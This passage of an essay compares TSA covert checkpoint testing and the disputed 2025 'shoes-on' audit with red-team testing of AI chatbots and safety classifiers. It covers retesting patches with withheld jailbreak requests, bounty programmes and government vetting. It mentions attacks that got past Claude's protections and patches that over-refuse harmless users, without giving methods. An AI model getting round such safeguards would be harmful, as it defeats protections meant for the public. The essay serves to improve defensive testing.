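| Improve airport staff's tests, document how headquarters tests check them, and analyze the results nationally (three recommendations) | Found both sets of results too unreliable for national analysis and developed a new program, Index Testing |
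| Share good practice between airports | Visited 20 of the largest airports and launched an internal website in February 2020 |

Index Testing, which TSA developed by March 2020, tracks detection rates for certain items at selected airports over time. Starting again was probably better than trying to make the old data usable, but the new rates can't show whether screening has improved since the years before 2020.

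### The airport audit of 2025

On July 8, 2025, Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, ended the rule requiring most passengers to take off their shoes at airport checkpoints. The department's inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, was overseeing covert tests of checkpoints. On August 26 he sent Noem a "seven-day letter", a rare and urgent notice that the head of an agency must pass on to Congress within a week. His office had concluded that the policy created a new vulnerability, according to *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem's Reckless 'Shoes On' Airport Screening Policy*, from the office of Tammy Duckworth, the senior Democrat on the Senate's aviation subcommittee.

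On September 18 the department restricted the finding to 13 people: seven of its own employees, three members of Congress, two employees of the inspector general and one person in the Executive Office of the President. None of them was in TSA's leadership, CBS News reported, and sharing the finding further required Noem's written permission. Cuffari later wrote that from that day his office had been unable to discuss the substance of the audit with TSA.

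Cuffari issued the final report on November 1. The department then had 90 days, until January 30, 2026, to state whether it agreed and what it would do. His office sent letters in December, February and March but got no answer. In late March the recommendations were still officially "open and unresolved".

It is less clear how much TSA knew. According to Tammy Duckworth's office, TSA's acting head, Ha Nguyen McNeill, testified under oath that she had read the final report in November and agreed with its findings and recommendations. The restriction may have kept the auditors from talking to TSA but still allowed her to read the report, or her copy may have left out the restricted finding. If she read the full report, secrecy doesn't explain why TSA missed the January deadline.

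The department's spokespeople called the report misleading, said that all the recommended steps had been taken, and cited more than 1,000 red-team tests as evidence that the policy hadn't made airports less safe, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. Noem also told lawmakers under oath that the recommendations had been implemented. Cuffari replied on March 4 that he had received no written or oral evidence of this.

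The department gave only the number of tests, 1,000. They might settle the matter if enough of them covered the vulnerability the auditors had found and the inspector general could see the results, but tests of other scenarios would be no evidence about that vulnerability.

Noem left office in March, and Markwayne Mullin replaced her. On April 3 Duckworth demanded that TSA withdraw the policy until it had fixed the problem and the inspector general had tested the repair. The formal response was still missing then, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy* (2026), and no resolution seems to have been reported since. TSA may have repaired something without announcing it, but the inspector general's auditors can't check whether the repair worked until TSA tells him what it has done.

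International Airport Review's *Disturbing TSA failures* reports that TSA's head at the time joined the inspector general in briefing a House committee on the 2017 tests, even though the findings were classified. Classifying a finding therefore doesn't have to keep it from the people responsible for fixing the fault. An organisation that restricts a finding should give those people access first.

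### How to test a repair

TSA's Inspection office runs follow-up covert tests only in some cases, and only after TSA has closed the vulnerability. Requiring a successful retest before closing a vulnerability would be safer.

Retests can make a repair look more effective than it was, because organisations tend to repair whatever did worst. Suppose 100 airports all have a true failure rate of 50%, and each gets ten tests. By chance, about five airports will fail eight or more. If TSA retrains and retests the officers at those five, each airport will fail about five tests out of ten, even if the retraining was useless. It is fairer to retrain a random half of the worst airports first, then retest both halves and compare them. Distinguishing a failure rate of 25% from one of 50% takes about 58 tests in each half.

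An AI company can retrain a classifier within days, but the patch may block only the reported requests. Testers can check this by holding some back. If 40 requests got through, they give the company a random 20 and keep the rest. Suppose the patched classifier blocks all 20 shared requests, but 15 of the others still get through. The classifier has then learned to recognize the shared examples, but most of the weakness remains.

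Holding requests back for the retest leaves a known weakness open, so testers should retest within days and give the company the 20 withheld requests right after. If the fault is serious enough, they should hand over everything immediately and write new requests for the retest. Either way, the company should run the patched classifier on ordinary traffic, because the easiest way to pass a retest is to refuse many more users with harmless requests.

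A retest after a classifier patch has to include the reviewers, because the patch doesn't correct their errors and may make their work harder. In the earlier example, reviewers with a 70% hit rate would recognize 63 of the 90 threats that the classifier flagged. Suppose a patch raises the 90 to 95 but doubles the false flags. Reviewers now see one threat in about 2,100 flags instead of one in 1,112. If this lowers their hit rate below about 66%, they will recognize fewer threats than before the patch, even though the classifier flags more of them.

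### What the AI companies have promised

After the 2026 chatbot test, the four companies assured GAO that they had improved their safeguards, which is a weaker claim than having found and fixed the faults the investigators used. GAO shared its findings with the companies that asked for them, according to ABC News, but the timing isn't public. The tests took place in the spring and GAO dated its report October 16, so a company that waited for the report would have left its weaknesses open for months. Testers should send the details within days, without waiting for a request.

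GAO's report contains no recommendations to the chatbot companies. GAO could return to TSA years later and check nine specific promises, but the companies have given it only general assurances to check.

Bounty programmes give outsiders a reason to report faults, but only the faults a company has agreed to pay for. Anthropic's bounty was for universal jailbreaks, so someone who reported that a banned user had returned, or that reviewers were dismissing real threats, would have earned nothing. A company that wants to hear about such failures needs a reporting channel with broader terms. The company should promise an acknowledgment and a date for the repair, and let the person who found the fault retest the system afterwards.

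Government testers can report faults privately before attackers find them. CyberScoop reported that US and UK researchers who worked with Anthropic found several attacks that got past Claude's protections. California Insider's *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models* reports that the three companies have agreed to let the US government vet new models for security risks. Such vetting helps check refusals and classifiers, but it probably reveals little about the reviewers who will handle flags once the model is in use. An outside auditor could cover more by asking for a list of every open fault, with its owner and age, and for the retest that justified closing each closed fault.

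### How much to publish

The usual argument for secrecy is that publishing a failure rate encourages attackers. In the earlier model of deterrence, an attacker who needs a 90% chance of success might try after learning that screening fails 96% of the time, but would not if the published rate were 80%. Secrecy therefore protects the public most when screening is very bad, which is also when the public has the most reason to demand that it be fixed.

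The argument for keeping failure rates secret is weaker for a chatbot than for an airport checkpoint. A user can estimate a chatbot's failure rate in an evening by sending it requests, while a passenger can't safely test a checkpoint that way. Publishing the chatbot's rate therefore gives attackers little that they couldn't find out for themselves.

Security researchers often give a software company about 90 days to repair a fault and then publish the details, partly so that customers can protect themselves. But the possible victims of an attack planned with a chatbot can't install a patch, so publishing the test method would help attackers much more than anyone else. GAO was right to withhold it. GAO also withheld which platform gave which answers. That decision is easier to question, because a company under less public pressure may repair its product more slowly, but the results were too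 limited to rank the platforms.

It is unclear whether publicity speeds up repairs. The retraining order of June 2015 came in the same month as the news of the 67 failures, while the restricted audit of 2025 went months without a formal response. But the audit still had no formal response in April 2026, after weeks of press coverage, so publicity does not reliably prompt one.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the number of attempts and failures, the layers tested, and the number and age of the faults still open. If an owner misses the deadline, the testers can also publish that fact, again without revealing the method. GAO came close to this in 2019, when it gave the age of TSA's open vulnerabilities without revealing what most of them were.
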